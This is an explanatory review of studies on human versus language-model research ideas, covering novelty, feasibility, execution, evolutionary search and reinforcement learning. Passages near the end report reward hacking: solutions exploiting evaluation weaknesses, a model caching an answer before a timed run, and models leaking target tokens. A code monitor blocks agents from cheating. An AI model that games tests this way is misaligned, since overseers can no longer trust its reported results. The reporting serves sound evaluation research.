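Si and colleagues recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing, most of them doctoral students, to write one project proposal each. They chose from seven topics, all on "novel prompting methods" for a purpose such as reducing false statements or improving generated code. They had ten days and spent five and a half hours on average. Each received $300, and the five whose ideas scored highest received another $1,000.

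For every human proposal, an automated system running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied one on the same topic. It worked in five steps:

1. Search for papers on the topic and rank them by relevance.
2. Write 4,000 short seed ideas per topic, with an instruction not to repeat earlier ones.
3. Delete any seed idea whose embedding is too close to that of an earlier one (a similarity above 0.8). About 200 of the 4,000 survived.
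4. Expand the survivors into full proposals, and reject those that match an existing paper, have an inconsistent set-up or need more labour or hardware than a typical university laboratory has. This check removed about 1%.
5. Compare the remaining proposals in pairs over five rounds and rank them by how often they win.

Even 200 may overstate the variety. The nearest neighbour of one seed idea, "Quantum Superposition Confidence Prompting", was "Quantum Superposition Prompting". Their similarity was 0.77, so the rule treats them as distinct.

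One group contained the 49 top-ranked proposals. For another group of 49, the paper's first author read the system's proposals and chose the best. The two groups share 17 or 18 ideas (the paper gives both figures), so reviewers saw about 80 different model ideas and 49 human ones.

A language model then rewrote every proposal in the same style. In a small check, experts who tried to tell human ideas from model ideas were right half the time, no better than guessing. Seventy-nine researchers wrote 298 reviews without knowing who or what had produced each idea. They scored novelty, excitement, feasibility, expected effectiveness and overall merit from 1 to 10. A novelty score of 5 means an idea differs too little from existing work for a new paper, and a 6 means it probably differs enough. The feasibility score reflects whether a typical doctoral student could complete the project in one or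 two months with limited computing hardware.

### Higher novelty, similar feasibility

The table shows the average scores across reviews.

| Rating | Human ideas | Model ideas | Model ideas chosen by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

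Several reviews may concern the same idea or come from the same reviewer, so they are not fully independent. Si and colleagues therefore analysed the scores in four ways. Three analyses treated each review, each idea or each reviewer as one data point, and the fourth used a mixed-effects model, which allows for differences between topics, ideas and reviewers at once. The next table gives the difference in score from the human ideas, first for the model's top-ranked ideas and then for the model ideas a person chose. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference (*p* < 0.05).

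| Analysis | Novelty | Feasibility | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| By review | +0.80\*, +0.97\* | −0.27, −0.17 | +0.17, +0.66\* |
| By idea | +0.76\*, +0.92\* | −0.23, −0.12 | +0.14, +0.63 |
| By reviewer | +0.94\*, +0.86\* | −0.29, −0.08 | +0.24, +0.66\* |
| Mixed-effects model | +0.76\*, +0.90\* | −0.30, −0.18 | +0.14, +0.61 |

The model's ideas scored higher for novelty in every analysis. Their feasibility scores were always slightly lower, but never significantly. The overall score was significantly higher only for the ideas that a person had chosen, and only in two of the four analyses.

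The paper's summary describes the model's ideas as "slightly weaker on feasibility", and other researchers have gone further. Li and colleagues, who built the separate novelty and feasibility controls in *LDC*, took the ratings as a sign that the two goals conflict, but the ratings don't establish this. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Ground, Iterate, Trace*, cite the ratings for the claim that systems "prompted to be bold" produce more novel but slightly less feasible ideas. The survey *How Is Automated Research Evaluated* (2026) more accurately describes the differences in feasibility as not significant.

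The ratings don't show that the groups were equally feasible either. In the analyses by review and by idea, the *p*-values for feasibility are 1.00, which looks like strong evidence of equality. They are that high because Si and colleagues adjusted them for the number of comparisons, which multiplies each *p*-value and caps it at 1. Without the adjustment, the gap of 0.27 points would have a *p*-value of about 0.29. The mixed-effects model puts the gap at −0.30 with a standard error of 0.294, which gives a 95% confidence interval of:

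−0.30 ± 1.96 × 0.294 = −0.88 to 0.28

The model's ideas could be almost a full point less feasible than the human ideas or slightly more feasible. Si and colleagues acknowledge that their study was too small to settle the question.

The correlation between the proposals' novelty and feasibility scores was −0.073, which is close to zero. If novelty generally made ideas less feasible, the correlation should have been more strongly negative.

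Si and colleagues did not vary a novelty instruction, so even a large, significant gap would not have measured the effect of one. People and the model received the same topic descriptions, template and worked example, but differed in almost everything else. The system could search thousands of its own ideas for the best, while 37 of the 49 people thought of theirs on the spot. On average, the writers placed their submissions in the top 43% of their own past ideas, so the submissions were roughly typical for them.

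The reviewers' comments suggest that the model and human proposals had different strengths. Reviewers criticised some model proposals for vague methods, unsuitable datasets or unrealistic assumptions. One proposal called for further training of BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model, even though the prompt had told the system to consider feasibility. Human proposals tended to stay closer to existing work and familiar datasets, and one reviewer expected a human proposal to work but not to be groundbreaking.

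Choosing among the model's ideas by hand raised the average of every score, including novelty and feasibility. The gains were small, and Si and colleagues did not test the two groups of model ideas against each other. A person can reject impractical ideas while keeping unusual ones, which may explain why average feasibility did not fall as novelty rose.

### What the overall score rewards

Reviewers' overall scores for ideas had little relation to their feasibility scores. The overall score correlated at 0.854 with excitement, 0.725 with novelty and 0.642 with expected effectiveness, but only 0.097 with feasibility. Squaring these correlations shows that the overall score shared about 53% of its variation with novelty and less than 1% with feasibility.

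Someone who ranks proposals by such an overall score may therefore reward novelty and overlook impracticality. If an instruction to be novel raised novelty by one point and lowered feasibility by two, the overall score might well go up. Feasibility may have had little effect on the overall score because most proposals were feasible enough for the differences not to matter. Every group's average feasibility score was above 6, the level at which a student could finish the project with reasonable planning. But individual feasibility scores ran from 1 to 10, so reviewers considered some proposals close to impossible.

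Reviewers also disagreed about which ideas were good. Si and colleagues repeatedly split each idea's reviewers into two halves, used one half to pick the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and checked whether the other half agreed. The two halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. For two machine learning conferences, the same kind of comparison gives 66.0% for papers at NeurIPS 2021 and 71.9% for papers about language models at ICLR 2024. Reviewers of proposals have to guess the results that reviewers of papers can see. Si and colleagues planned a follow-up in which researchers would carry out the ideas.

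### An experiment that changed the instruction

Liu, Dubova and colleagues (2026) varied the instruction in *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity*. They asked 140 people and seven language models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, to invent features for ten everyday products, such as a backpack, a sofa and a car.

One version of the task, called cross-domain mapping, gave participants a random source of inspiration, such as a cactus or an orchestra. They described a property of the source and turned it into a feature of the product. The other version asked for an unmet user need and a feature that would meet it, an approach that tends to produce incremental improvements. For each version, seventy people wrote 700 ideas and the models wrote another 700, for a total of 2,800.

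To hide differences in style, o3 rewrote every idea as a short product description that left out the source of inspiration or the user need. Liu and colleagues recruited 1,002 people online and excluded the 108 who failed attention checks. About ten people rated each idea from 1 to 5 on originality, utility, feasibility with current technology and whether it deserved investment.

Cross-domain mapping raised the average originality of people's ideas from 2.57 to 2.93 but did not help the models on average. Liu and colleagues estimate that its effect was 0.48 points larger for people than for models, which implies that the models' originality fell by about 0.12. They suggest that models already draw on remote associations without being prompted, which leaves less for a random source to add.

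The two best models, o3 and Claude Sonnet 4, did benefit when the source was distant enough from the product. Their originality rose by 0.12 points for the more distant half of the pairs and by 0.24 for the most distant tenth. The 0.24 figure comes from only about ten of the 100 pairs, so it is less certain than the results for people.

For feasibility, Liu and colleagues focus on the most original tenth of the ideas from people and from models. The table shows how much higher the models' ideas scored than people's. Asterisks mark significant differences.

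| Rating | User need | Cross-domain mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | +0.32\* | +0.02 |
| Feasibility | −0.06 | +0.26\* |
| Utility | +0.14 | +0.81\* |
| Worth investing in | +0.12 | +0.60\* |

With a random source of inspiration, people's most original ideas matched the models' in originality but were less feasible and much less useful. One participant, given a pickle as inspiration, proposed a green desk that smells of vinegar and releases juice when squeezed. The idea scored 4.78 for originality and 1.22 for utility. With the user-need instruction, people's most original ideas were less original than the models' but about as useful and feasible.

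These gaps are between people and models given the same instruction, so they don't measure how much the instruction changed the feasibility of either group's ideas. The user-need version explicitly asks for something useful, so it isn't a neutral baseline. Some of the difference in utility may come from dropping that request, and the rest from adding a strange source of inspiration.

Liu and colleagues conclude that as ideas become more original, those from people lose more of their other qualities than those from models. They have a plausible explanation for the difference in utility. The paper's first author scored all 1,400 cross-domain ideas by whether they copied a source's appearance or its mechanism. People mostly copied appearances, such as a car with bumpy, pickle-green paint, while models mostly copied mechanisms, such as tiny capsules of brine that seal scratches in the paint.

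Among the models' ideas, those that copied mechanisms more closely were rated more original and slightly more useful, but less feasible. Each additional point on the five-point mechanism scale was associated with 0.14 more points for originality, 0.06 more for utility and 0.15 fewer for feasibility. Only one person did the scoring, and these associations don't prove that deeper analogies cause the differences.

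### Why the correlations differ so much

The correlation between originality and feasibility was −0.74 across all 2,800 product ideas, and Liu and colleagues found the same pattern when they looked at people's ideas and models' ideas separately. The correlation was −0.07 in the ratings of research proposals that Si and colleagues collected. Chan and Schunn found a correlation of 0.00 for the ideas people had posted on OpenIDEO.

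Part of the difference comes from the number of raters, because averaging many ratings removes much of the noise that pulls correlations towards zero. The strength of that pull depends on reliability, which measures how closely the averages from two similar groups of raters would agree:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of score 1 × reliability of score 2)

A later 2026 version of *Assessing the Effect of Cross-Domain Mapping on Creativity* reports reliabilities of 0.81 for originality and 0.80 for feasibility, with about ten ratings per idea. Under the Spearman–Brown formula, which estimates reliability for shorter tests, a single person's rating would have a reliability of about 0.30 for originality and 0.29 for feasibility. With one rating per idea, the correlation of −0.74 between the two would weaken to about −0.27. This estimate is rough because it assumes that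 one person's errors on the two scales are unrelated.

A small number of reviews could therefore hide most of a strong trade-off, but noise is unlikely to explain the whole gap between −0.27 and −0.07. The topics also differed. Si and colleagues chose prompting research because its projects need little hardware and a student can finish them quickly. A proposal for a new kind of prompt can be unusual and still require only a few calls to a model. The product ideas ranged from a television that comes with a cleaning towel to a phone that produces enough wind to blow a person away.

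Who does the rating may also affect the scores. Members of the public rated the product ideas by intuition, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people judge feasibility against the solutions they can imagine. Raters may therefore give a product a lower feasibility score even when engineers know how to build it.

### Ratings from other sciences

Prompting research is a narrow field. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides much broader evidence. Bao and colleagues took recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, extracted the puzzle each one addresses, and had 26 language models propose hypotheses without seeing the preprint's own. The scientists who wrote each preprint then rated five of the models' hypotheses from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to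 pursue them. After removing careless answers, Bao and colleagues had 25,139 sets of ratings from 5,259 scientists.

Scientists rated hypotheses that resembled their own work as more feasible and more probable, but less novel. An increase of 0.1 in embedding similarity was associated with ratings about 0.23 points higher for feasibility, 0.34 higher for probability and 0.32 lower for novelty. This looks like a trade-off, although a familiar approach may also seem more feasible to scientists because their own laboratory already has the equipment and skills.

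Bao and colleagues also trained a model to predict which of two hypotheses a scientist would rate as more novel. The hypothesis it chose was the one the scientist found more feasible in 41% to 49% of pairs, depending on the field, compared with 50% for guessing. Hypotheses that seemed more novel were therefore slightly less likely to seem feasible, but the link was weak, as it was for the research proposals.

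The scientists gave feasibility more weight than the reviewers of prompting research had. This may be because scientists, unlike reviewers, lose months of work if they pursue an impractical project. With the other ratings held constant, each additional point for probability was associated with 0.31 more points for willingness to pursue a hypothesis, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Bao and colleagues found that the preference for probable hypotheses was strongest in biology and medicine, where failed experiments are expensive.

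Social scientists rated the models' hypotheses lower for novelty, feasibility and probability than scientists in the other fields did. The gaps were small and may partly reflect different standards, but they show that a group of ideas can seem worse on all three measures.

Like the comparison of research proposals, this study is limited because its prompts did not vary in how strongly they asked for novelty. The scientists also knew the hypotheses came from AI and did not rate human hypotheses alongside them.

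*More Than Can Be Said* (2026) comes closer to testing the instruction. It gave a model human inspiration from either a related or an unrelated field before the model wrote a research proposal. Unrelated inspiration was meant to make the proposals more original, but with a plain prompt it lowered the novelty score from 3.89 to 3.45 and raised feasibility. With InciteResearch, a system the paper introduces, unrelated inspiration raised novelty from 4.17 to 4.33 and lowered feasibility. Language models gave these scores, and the human check covered only 26 proposals about predicting the course of cancer.

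### Language models as judges

Expert reviews are slow and expensive, so many studies use language models as judges instead. Si and colleagues tested automated judges on the research proposals, and the best one agreed with the experts' ranking 53.3% of the time, slightly less often than the experts agreed with one another. Bao and colleagues tested three judges on the larger set of hypotheses, and none of the judges' ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings of novelty, feasibility or probability.

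Model judges tend to overrate the novelty of model ideas. In the tests by Bao and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the models' hypotheses an average novelty score of 6.67 and the scientists' hypotheses 4.36. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (Sinhahajari, Majumder and Poria, 2026) found a similar bias with research questions. Model judges rated generated questions as highly novel, while experts preferred the questions from real papers.

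Feasibility may be even harder to judge. In *HypER* (2025), experts' feasibility ratings had a rank correlation of −0.08 with a model's, compared with 0.51 for impact. That comparison covered only 15 hypotheses, so the true agreement could be much higher or lower.

Yu and colleagues reran the comparison of idea generators with newer models, using three models as judges. They tested four generators: a single plain prompt, Si and colleagues' system, the idea-writing stage of the automated research system The AI Scientist, and their own system, CAR, which combines concepts from a map of published papers. The judges scored ideas on 40 scientific topics, using a scale from 1 to 10.

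| Method | Originality, GPT-5.4 | Feasibility, GPT-5.4 | Originality, GLM-5.2 | Feasibility, GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 6.38 | 4.38 | 5.60 | 3.76 |
| System from Si and colleagues | 7.16 | 4.37 | 6.45 | 3.40 |
| The AI Scientist | 4.69 | 7.90 | 5.66 | 6.29 |
| CAR | 6.75 | 4.97 | 6.89 | 4.59 |

The scores don't show a consistent trade-off between originality and feasibility. With GPT-5.4, The AI Scientist's ideas were the least original and by far the most feasible, but the ideas from Si and colleagues' system were more original than those from a plain prompt and equally feasible. CAR scored higher than the plain prompt on both measures with both models. The generators differ in how they search the literature and revise their ideas, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of asking for novelty. Yu and colleagues checked the originality scores against the expert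 ratings from Si and colleagues and found a rank correlation of 0.36 to 0.38, so even the originality scores are only a rough guide to expert judgment.

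## Research ideas after they are carried out

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), Si, Hashimoto and Yang followed up their comparison of human and model proposals by recruiting 43 researchers to write the code and run the experiments for some of the ideas.

### Forty-three finished projects

The researchers named their preferred topics, and each received a random idea from those topics without learning whether a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written it. Nineteen carried out human ideas and 24 carried out model ideas. Each had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper, and they spent 103 hours on average. Another 58 experts, who didn't know where the ideas came from either, wrote 181 reviews of the papers and code.

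One of the human ideas was a way to make a model behave as if it had forgotten dangerous knowledge. One copy of the model flags questions that touch a forbidden topic, a second answers the harmless questions, a third deflects the flagged ones, and a fourth checks the final answer. According to the proposal, other researchers had already tried telling a model to pretend to forget. In the finished project, accuracy on multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology fell from 70.9% to 26.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on general knowledge fell only from 61.3% to 58.4%. Reviewers gave the project 5.3 out of 10 overall, where 5 is just below the standard for a major conference and 6 is just above it.

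The table compares the average scores that reviewers gave the 43 ideas as proposals with the scores that other reviewers gave the finished projects.

| Score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model ideas, before | Model ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

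On all four measures, the model ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas as proposals but lower after the experiments. The model ideas' effectiveness score fell by 1.88 points and their novelty score by 1.05, while the human ideas barely changed on either.

The model ideas clearly lost their lead over the human ideas, but it is less certain that they ended up worse. Their scores fell significantly more on every measure. But when Si and colleagues treated each idea as one data point, none of the final differences was significant. When they treated each review as a data point, every difference except the one in novelty was significant, but reviews of the same project are not independent.

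Part of the fall in effectiveness may come from which ideas the random draw picked. In the full set of proposals, expected effectiveness averaged about 5.5 for model ideas and 5.1 for human ideas. The model ideas in this study started higher, at 6.00, and the human ideas started lower, at 4.83. Noisy ratings tend to move back towards the average when ideas are rated again. If both groups had moved all the way back, the model ideas would have lost about 0.5 points and the human ideas would have gained about 0.3, which accounts for at most 0.8 of the 1.83-point difference between the two groups' changes. This effect can't explain the fall in novelty, because both groups started close to their averages on that measure.

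### Few ideas were impossible, but many were disappointing

Of the 66 people who took on an idea, 23 did not finish. Of these, 22 left for personal reasons, and one found the idea so vague that carrying it out would have meant inventing the method. Nearly all the ideas were therefore valid, if validity means only that someone could carry them out. The relative decline of the model ideas was mostly a decline in quality among valid proposals.

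The people who carried out the ideas helped keep that execution rate high. They could change experimental details but not the proposed method, and they made about three changes per idea in both groups. Some of these changes fixed flaws in the plans. One model idea relied on a dataset that does not exist, another named two datasets that lacked the social information its experiment needed, and a third included a comparison that is impossible on a model whose internal workings are private. An automated system that followed these plans literally would have failed at those steps.

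The researchers also replaced parts of the plans that would have taken too much time or money. Six of the model ideas, but none of the human ones, involved having people judge the outputs, and the researchers used automatic judging instead. For an idea called "Sociolinguistic Role-Play Prompting", the plan to recruit native speakers was impractical but had raised the proposal's score, because it was a major reason reviewers found the proposal exciting. A reviewer of the finished project then criticised the lack of human judgement. Leaving out all six ideas hardly changes the results, so these substitutions explain little of the overall fall.

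Si and colleagues attribute most of the fall in scores to the extra information reviewers had once the projects were finished. Reviewers of proposals often assumed that the method would work and judged how exciting it would be if it did, while reviewers of finished projects nearly always considered the results. One idea from a language model, "Empathetic Cascading Networks", did little better than a basic prompt asking for empathy. Reviewers of finished projects also noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable measures and high computing requirements, which had mostly been overlooked in the proposals.

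This explanation is incomplete, because reviewers applied the same standards to the human ideas. Stricter reviewing could account for the 0.63-point fall in the human ideas' overall score, but the model ideas' score fell by 1.98 points. Careless work on the model ideas is an unlikely cause, because reviewers rated the code equally good in both groups and found the projects about equally faithful to the original plans. This was true even though the people assigned model ideas spent 19 fewer hours on average. The model's proposals probably had more weaknesses that were hard to see on paper.

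Newer models' proposals may still be stronger in presentation than in their chance of success. In blind reviews reported in *IdeaTaste* (2026), AI proposals scored 20 points below real papers from 2026 on expected success, but only 4 points below on presentation. However, the reviewers rated proposals rather than results, and the real papers had the advantage of describing completed research.

Si and colleagues again did not vary a novelty instruction, but their data allow a rough check on whether novel ideas worked less well. Across the finished projects, novelty and effectiveness scores were positively correlated (0.29), whereas a trade-off would produce a negative correlation. Reviewers may have rated novelty more generously when the results were good. That could also help explain why the novelty scores of the model ideas fell, since changes in novelty scores closely followed changes in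 overall scores (a correlation of 0.81).

The novelty scores of the proposals did not predict those of the finished projects. The correlation was −0.02 for model ideas and −0.08 for human ideas. With 24 model ideas, the data are consistent with a true correlation as high as about 0.4. Even so, choosing proposals for their rated novelty may not lead to projects that experts consider novel.

### When a machine carries out the ideas

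At about 100 hours per idea, people can test only a few dozen. Si, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, built an automated executor that can test hundreds. It works in four steps:

1. A language model reads an idea and the existing code, and writes ten candidate edits.
2. If an edit does not fit the code, the model sees the error message and revises the edit, up to twice. The first edit that fits goes forward.
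3. A scheduler finds free processors and runs the changed program.
4. The system records the program's score, or a failure if the program crashes.

They used it on two tasks. The pre-training task was to train a small language model from scratch in 25 minutes and reach the lowest possible loss, a measure of prediction error. The unmodified code reached a loss of 3.255. The post-training task was to improve an existing model's accuracy on mathematics problems. The unmodified code brought that accuracy to 48.0%.

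Whether an idea ran depended heavily on which model wrote the code. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 implemented 50 of its own post-training ideas, 84% produced a valid result, compared with 42% when GPT-5 implemented the same ideas. For pre-training ideas, the rates were 90% and 78%. Because the execution rate depends on both the ideas and the model implementing them, testing whether a novelty instruction lowers it requires using the same implementing model with and without the instruction.

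*Towards a Medical AI Scientist* (2026) reports similarly wide differences between systems on 57 medical AI research tasks. First-run success rates were 86% to 93% for its own pipeline, 60% to 75% for GPT-5 and 40% to 53% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, depending on how much freedom the system had. More freedom did not always lower the success rate. GPT-5 succeeded on 72% of tasks when reproducing existing methods and 75% when the task was open-ended.

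Even with a fixed executor, a low execution rate could penalise ambitious ideas in particular. Most failures that Si and colleagues saw involved complicated changes or software packages that the system could not install. One idea from Claude Opus 4.5 limited how far training could change the model, with stricter limits for the early part of each answer. It ran and reached 59.8% accuracy. A more elaborate version, which added separate limits for each group of answers, failed to run, so it is unknown whether it was a better or worse idea.

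The same problem affected two ideas that resembled recently published work. Claude Opus 4.5 proposed mixing information from the previous two or three tokens into each step of the model, but the executor couldn't get it to work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 proposed rewarding a model for giving varied answers. One version of that idea ran but reached only 19.2% accuracy, far below the unmodified code. These are selected examples, and a faulty implementation could explain the second result.

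Newer models rarely fail to produce a working program. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, 36 long research and engineering tasks. The models' execution scores, which reward working results and deduct for coding errors along the way, ranged from 0.88 to 0.97 out of 1. The researchers also examined each model's best solution to each task, 252 in all, and accepted the approach as novel in only three. The largest group, 44%, combined several established techniques. The tasks rewarded performance rather than novelty, so these figures don't show what the models could do if asked for something unusual.

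A program can also run and get a high score without doing its job, so an execution rate that counts such programs as valid is too high. Li and colleagues found that 16 of the 252 solutions exploited a weakness in the evaluation, five times as many as were novel. In a related experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro had to speed up a standard calculation. Its program saved the answer during an untimed warm-up and returned it during the timed run. While Si and colleagues were developing their pre-training task, models repeatedly changed the code in ways that let the trained model see the tokens it was supposed to predict. Si and colleagues blocked this by making the trained model predict one token at a time in the final test.

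### Tuning settings and changing the algorithm

Si and colleagues then used the executor to guide an evolutionary search. The first round consisted entirely of new ideas, 80 for pre-training and 50 for post-training. In each later round, part of the batch combined the strengths of earlier ideas that had beaten the unmodified code. The rest came from prompting the model with a random sample of earlier ideas and instructions to propose completely different ones. The two parts were equal at first, but the share built from successful ideas gradually grew.

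Within ten rounds, the search raised post-training accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, slightly above the best result from a Stanford class that had the same assignment (68.8%). In pre-training, it cut the time needed to reach a fixed loss from 35.9 to 19.7 minutes, although human experts had cut it to 2.1 minutes. With GPT-5, the search also did better than generating the same number of independent ideas and keeping the best.

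A language model sorted the search's proposals into two types. Tuning ideas change existing settings in the code, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step. Algorithmic ideas require new code. The table gives each model's results.

| Task and model | Share that were tuning ideas | Tuning: mean | Tuning: best | Algorithmic: mean | Algorithmic: best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
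| **Pre-training loss (lower is better)** | | | | | |
| GPT-5 | 15.4% | 3.254 | 3.195 | 3.894 | 3.170 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.3% | 3.251 | 3.208 | 3.679 | 3.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8.7% | 3.329 | 3.147 | 3.419 | 3.141 |
| **Post-training accuracy (higher is better)** | | | | | |
| GPT-5 | 5.0% | 45.0% | 50.2% | 44.5% | 60.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41.1% | 48.4% | 69.4% | 45.0% | 67.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7% | 44.4% | 50.4% | 46.5% | 61.6% |

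People often expect novel ideas to be worse on average but to include the best one, and GPT-5's pre-training ideas fit that pattern. Its algorithmic ideas had a worse mean loss than its tuning ideas (3.894 against 3.254), but the best algorithmic idea did better than the best tuning idea (3.170 against 3.195).

The best algorithmic idea outperformed the best tuning idea, but this is weak evidence in favor of algorithmic ideas because there were more of them. GPT-5 produced 800 pre-training ideas, of which about 677 were algorithmic and 123 were tuning. If the type of idea made no difference, the best of the 800 would still have been algorithmic about 85% of the time. A fairer test would repeatedly draw 123 algorithmic ideas at random and compare the best of each draw with the best tuning idea. Si and colleagues have published the individual results, so others could run this test.

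A few very bad results may also have raised the mean loss for algorithmic ideas, so a typical one may have been nearly as good as a typical tuning idea. For example, if nine ideas in ten reached a loss of 3.25 and the tenth destabilized training and finished at 9.7, the mean would be about 3.89, close to GPT-5's figure for algorithmic ideas. Failed runs have no loss to average, so the means also don't show which type of idea failed to run more often.

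The pattern did not hold everywhere. On post-training, Claude Sonnet 4.5's tuning ideas had a better mean and a better top result than its algorithmic ideas, although there were fewer of them. Its best idea replaced the standard training objective with a simpler one and then adjusted the settings precisely. On the same task, Claude Opus 4.5's algorithmic ideas were better on both measures, but it had only about 18 tuning ideas for comparison.

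The division into tuning and algorithmic ideas is also only a rough proxy for novelty. Adding a textbook technique counts as algorithmic if the original code lacks it, and even an unusual combination of existing settings counts as tuning. Many of the best proposals mixed both. For example, Claude Opus 4.5's best pre-training idea added several architectural changes, averaged the model's weights over training and adjusted half a dozen settings.

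### Training a model to propose ideas that succeed

In the evolutionary search, the models that proposed ideas stayed the same and only their prompts changed. Si and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself. They trained Qwen3-30B with GRPO, a standard method that compares a group of outputs with one another. Each round of training on the pre-training task went as follows:

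1. The model read the existing code and proposed 128 ideas.
2. The executor implemented and ran them.
3. Each idea that ran earned a reward of 1 divided by its loss. Each idea that failed earned 0.
4. Training made ideas with above-average rewards more likely and ideas with below-average rewards less likely.

The average reward for the model's ideas rose from 0.194 to 0.246 over 68 rounds, but the highest reward in each round went up and down without a clear upward trend.

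The reward formula helps explain why. An idea that runs but improves nothing has a loss of 3.255 and receives a reward of 1/3.255, or 0.307. The best idea from the whole evolutionary search, with a loss of 3.141, would receive 0.318, only 0.011 more. An idea that fails to run receives 0. An idea as good as the best one would therefore have to run in about 96.5% of attempts (0.307/0.318) to match the average reward of an idea that always runs but improves nothing.

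The rise in average reward could have come entirely from fewer failures. If every idea that ran had matched the unmodified code, a success rate of about 63% would give the initial average and about 80% would give the final one. The paper also presents the change as a fall in average loss from 5.150 to 4.066. These are the reciprocals of the average rewards, which include zeros for failed ideas, so they do not describe the losses of the ideas that ran.

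The model increasingly proposed two simple changes that reliably worked. One replaced the network's method of rescaling its internal values with another standard method, and the other averaged the network's weights during training. These two changes accounted for 51 of the 128 ideas at the start and 119 by the end. The model also reasoned for less time before proposing an idea. Ideas that followed long reasoning had more often failed to run, probably because they were more complicated, so the training favoured short reasoning.

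Si and colleagues tried three remedies on the post-training task. Showing the model earlier ideas brought no significant improvement. Rewarding longer outputs kept the reasoning from getting shorter, but the total reward did not rise. Penalising ideas that resembled those from the previous round kept the proposals varied, but they worked no better than proposals from the original training. The researchers stopped these runs early, so the results give little evidence of what longer training would have done.

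### Rewards that leave room for risky ideas

Such a collapse can also occur without zero rewards for failed programs. *REI* (Zou, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also used GRPO, but its rewards came from a model that predicted how useful an idea would be, so no program had to run. On a benchmark built from people's improvements to the same kind of pre-training code, the share of ideas from the most common family of methods rose from 41.5% to 62.1%. The chance that at least one of eight ideas came from the right family fell from 78.3% to 69.6%. In a separate analysis, more accurate predictions made the concentration worse because they favoured the leading family more consistently.

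Measures of vocabulary and phrasing changed by only 2% to 8%, while measures of the variety of methods changed by 18% to 29%, so a novelty score based on wording would have missed most of the collapse.

Zou and colleagues reduced the problem by lowering the rewards for ideas from families that usually score well and raising them for ideas from families that usually score badly, while leaving the reward for the best idea in each family unchanged. On the benchmark, the most common family's share fell to 33.5%, and the chance of including the right family rose to 91.3%. They also had a coding system carry out ideas for a commercial recommendation system. With the adjustment, at least one of the top three ideas improved the recommendation system in 83% of cases, up from 79%. The top idea alone succeeded about as often as before (69% against 68%), so the benefit came mainly from having several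 different ideas to test.

Another approach is to train for the best result instead of the average. Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, trained a model on a single problem at a time with an objective that gives extra weight to high rewards:

*J* = log E[exp(β*R*)]

Here *R* is the reward, E is the average over the model's attempts, and β sets how strongly the objective favours the highest rewards. Suppose a safe idea always earns 1, while a risky idea earns 2 once in ten attempts and 0 otherwise. The safe idea has the higher average, 1 against 0.2, and with β = 1 it also has the higher objective, 1 against about 0.49. With β = 5, the safe idea scores 5 and the risky idea scores log(0.9 + 0.1 × e¹⁰), or about 7.7, so training favours the risky idea even though it usually fails.

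Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared training objectives on a competition to write a fast program for graphics processors. Invalid programs earned zero, as in the experiment with Qwen3-30B. The table gives the running time, in microseconds, of each method's best program.

| Training | Builds on earlier solutions | Starts from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the highest rewards | 1,203 | 5,274 |
| Favours the average reward | 1,986 | 5,329 |
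| None | 2,061 | 5,352 |

Among the methods that built on earlier solutions, training for the average reward was barely better than no training, while training for the highest rewards produced a program faster than the best human entry (1,371 microseconds). The choice of objective made almost no difference for methods that started from scratch. The comparison covers only one problem, but there, training that tolerated failure helped only when the model could improve on its earlier successes.

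## Automated searches that demand novelty

Si and colleagues used their automated executor to run an evolutionary search, which follows a loop that many systems now share. A language model proposes a candidate, the system checks it against the constraints and scores it with a test, and the best candidates go into the prompt for the next proposal. An invalid proposal wastes one turn and does not spoil the final answer. But because each proposal builds on earlier ones, a demand for novelty affects the whole search as well as individual proposals.

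### A novelty filter for automated researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, built agents that look for ways to train bad behaviour out of small language models. Each agent runs on Claude Opus 4.8 and works on one problem at a time. Two of the ten problems are sycophancy, where a model gives in to a user's stated belief instead of holding to the truth, and power seeking, where it takes harmful or covert actions for an advantage it doesn't need. Five agents work in parallel for up to 48 hours, and each turn of the loop goes as follows:

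1. The agent reads a shared survey of the literature and a leaderboard of everyone's results.
2. It chooses a training method and writes a short paper describing it, before any results exist.
3. A monitor reads the code and rejects methods that use benchmark data or copy answers from a stronger model.
4. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
5. A separate evaluator scores the trained model, and the agent posts the result for the others to see.

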